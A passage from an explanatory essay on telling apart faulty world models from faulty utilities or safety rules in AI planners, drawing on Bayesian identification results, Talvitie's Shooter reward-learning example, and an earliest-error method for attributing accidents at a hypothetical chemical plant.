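Giving a system evidence is a less reliable way to tell the two failures apart than setting its probability directly. Suppose a laboratory result is ten times as likely if a neighbour will fall ill. Under Bayes' rule, both planners multiply their probability of illness by ten and then rescale. If one planner's utilities offset its different probabilities, as in the betting example, the products of probability and utility still match and the two planners react identically. A language model may also not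 accept the evidence, which complicated the AISI replay experiment.

Economists have found ways to solve this problem for people, whose predictions nobody can edit. Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) proves that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people make each choice under two amounts of information, one strictly greater than the other. Frequencies help because the chance of receiving each signal depends on probabilities and not on utilities. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a summary of a talk by Lu, gives the assumptions that the person updates by Bayes' rule and that the signals affect beliefs but not tastes. A planner with a faulty world model raises a further concern, because signals may arrive more or less often than the model predicts.

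*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) adds a second event in which the person has no stake once the original event is settled. A simple version at the plant could use a laboratory test whose result doesn't matter to the planner once it is settled whether anyone is ill. Bets on the test that pay only if someone is ill reveal the probability the planner assigns to a positive result when someone is ill. The value of money can't distort these bets, because it is the same whether the test is positive or negative.

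Suppose such bets show that the planner expects a positive result 90% of the time if someone falls ill and 10% of the time otherwise. If the planner also accepts a known overall rate of positive results, we can calculate the probability it assigns to illness. An overall rate of 18% implies a 10% chance of illness, and a rate of 10.8% implies 1%.

So the two failures can lead a planner to identical choices and still be distinguishable by other means. But engineers who confirm the predicted 10% chance of illness still have to ask people whether the loss should be 10 or 100, because a correct prediction doesn't show how bad illness is.

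### Rewards for states that never occur

Checking the two components separately assumes that each can be right or wrong independently of the other. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a case where this assumption fails because a faulty world model predicts states that can't exist.

The example is a simple video game called Shooter. A ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit on the bullseye earns 20, and any other hit earns 10. The shape of the explosion shows whether the bullet hit the bullseye. The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. The patch is too small to show the bullet below the target, so when a bullet hits the bullseye, the model predicts a garbled explosion that the real game never produces.

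Neither data from the game nor its rules determine what reward the garbled image should get. The image never appears in the game, so a reward function could give it any value and still be right about every real state. A reward function that checks for a proper explosion gives the image 0, so the planner counts the penalty for firing but no benefit. The best value for planning is 20, because this model represents a bullseye with that image.

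Talvitie compared three reward functions. The first encoded the game's rules correctly, the second was trained on real game images, and the third was trained on images the model generated. To train the third, Talvitie ran the game and the model side by side with the same actions and paired each of the model's images with the reward the game gave.

With a model trained to keep its errors from building up, the "perfect" reward function failed and the one trained on real images did poorly. The reward function trained on the model's images did about as well as planning with a perfect world model. These results are averages over 50 trials on one small game.

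A theorem in the paper explains why a wrong image can be harmless. For a game without randomness and action sequences fixed in advance,

**error in predicted value ≤ the discounted sum, over all steps, of the expected gap between the game's reward and the model's reward.**

The formula has no separate term for wrong images. If the model generates a garbled explosion and the reward function gives it 20, the gap at that step is zero. If the reward function gives it 0, the gap is 20.

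In Shooter, repairing either the world model or the reward is enough, whereas plan D at the plant passes the check unless engineers replace both the world model and the rule. A perfect world model would never generate the garbled explosion, so the original reward would work. A reward adapted to the faulty model also works. A replacement test would therefore identify whichever of the two it replaced as the cause.

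Safety rules can have the same problem. Suppose a faulty wind model predicts −3 ppm of gas X at the fence. The rule accepts the plan because −3 is below the limit of 5 ppm, although a real concentration can't be negative. The rule is correct for every physically possible reading, but a version that also rejected impossible readings would have caught the error.

Adapting the rule to the model is fragile, though, because a new world model may distort explosions differently, and the rule would then assign the value of 20 to the wrong image. Talvitie's method also needs real rewards for the action sequences in its training data. For a safety rule, that would mean carrying out some of the dangerous plans to see what harm they do.

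### Blaming the earliest error

Engineers investigating an accident still need to decide what to repair. Wang and colleagues distinguish six stages: data and observations, state and memory, dynamics, evaluation and planning, action and control, and feedback and updating. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

Under this rule, the failure in Shooter is a dynamics error, because the garbled image comes before the reward. The rule also distinguishes the two planners that vent gas Y, if their predictions were recorded. The wrong-risk planner's first error is its prediction of 1%, which is an error at the dynamics stage if its data were adequate. The wrong-loss planner predicts correctly and errs at the evaluation stage.

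The table applies the rule to several possible accidents at the plant.

| What the records show | Earliest stage to go wrong |
|---|---|
| The wind model was wrong in a light easterly wind, which its training data never included | Data and observations |
| The data included that wind, and the model received the right conditions but still predicted the wrong drift | Dynamics |
| The model warned that its forecast was unreliable, and the planner ignored the warning | Evaluation and planning |
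| The forecast was right, but the rule left out gas Y | Evaluation and planning |
| The plan was sound, but the valve closed ten minutes late | Action and control |
| A safety filter changed the planned action, and the log credited the result to the original plan | Feedback and updating |
| The fence monitor read 7 ppm, and nobody kept any other record | Unresolved |

What looks like a single wind-model error can therefore start in the data or in the dynamics. The repair depends on which, because more of the same data won't fix a model that failed to learn from the data it had. The evaluation stage also combines two failures, a missing hazard and an ignored warning, and only the first is a specification gap.

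The records have to cover every step, which Wang and colleagues list as the observations, the estimated state, the predicted results of the alternatives, the selected and executed actions, and the feedback. They also need times, since a reading that was correct an hour ago may be wrong when the planner uses it. The record of what was executed is easy to overlook, but if the valve never opened as planned, a mismatch between the forecast and the monitor is not evidence about the wind model.

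Such records show where a prediction differed from events, but a gap in the rule causes no such difference. Without separate evidence of harm, even a complete log of plan C would show no failure.

Wang and colleagues leave the cause unresolved, or list several candidates, when they can't identify a unique first error from the evidence. They note that studies of real systems often record the final behaviour without the steps that led to it. A trained policy may have no separate prediction to record. With a colour-only model like the one in the wax experiment, even a full log would lack the temperature, so no one could tell from it whether the pan was already too hot when the robot decided to leave it there.
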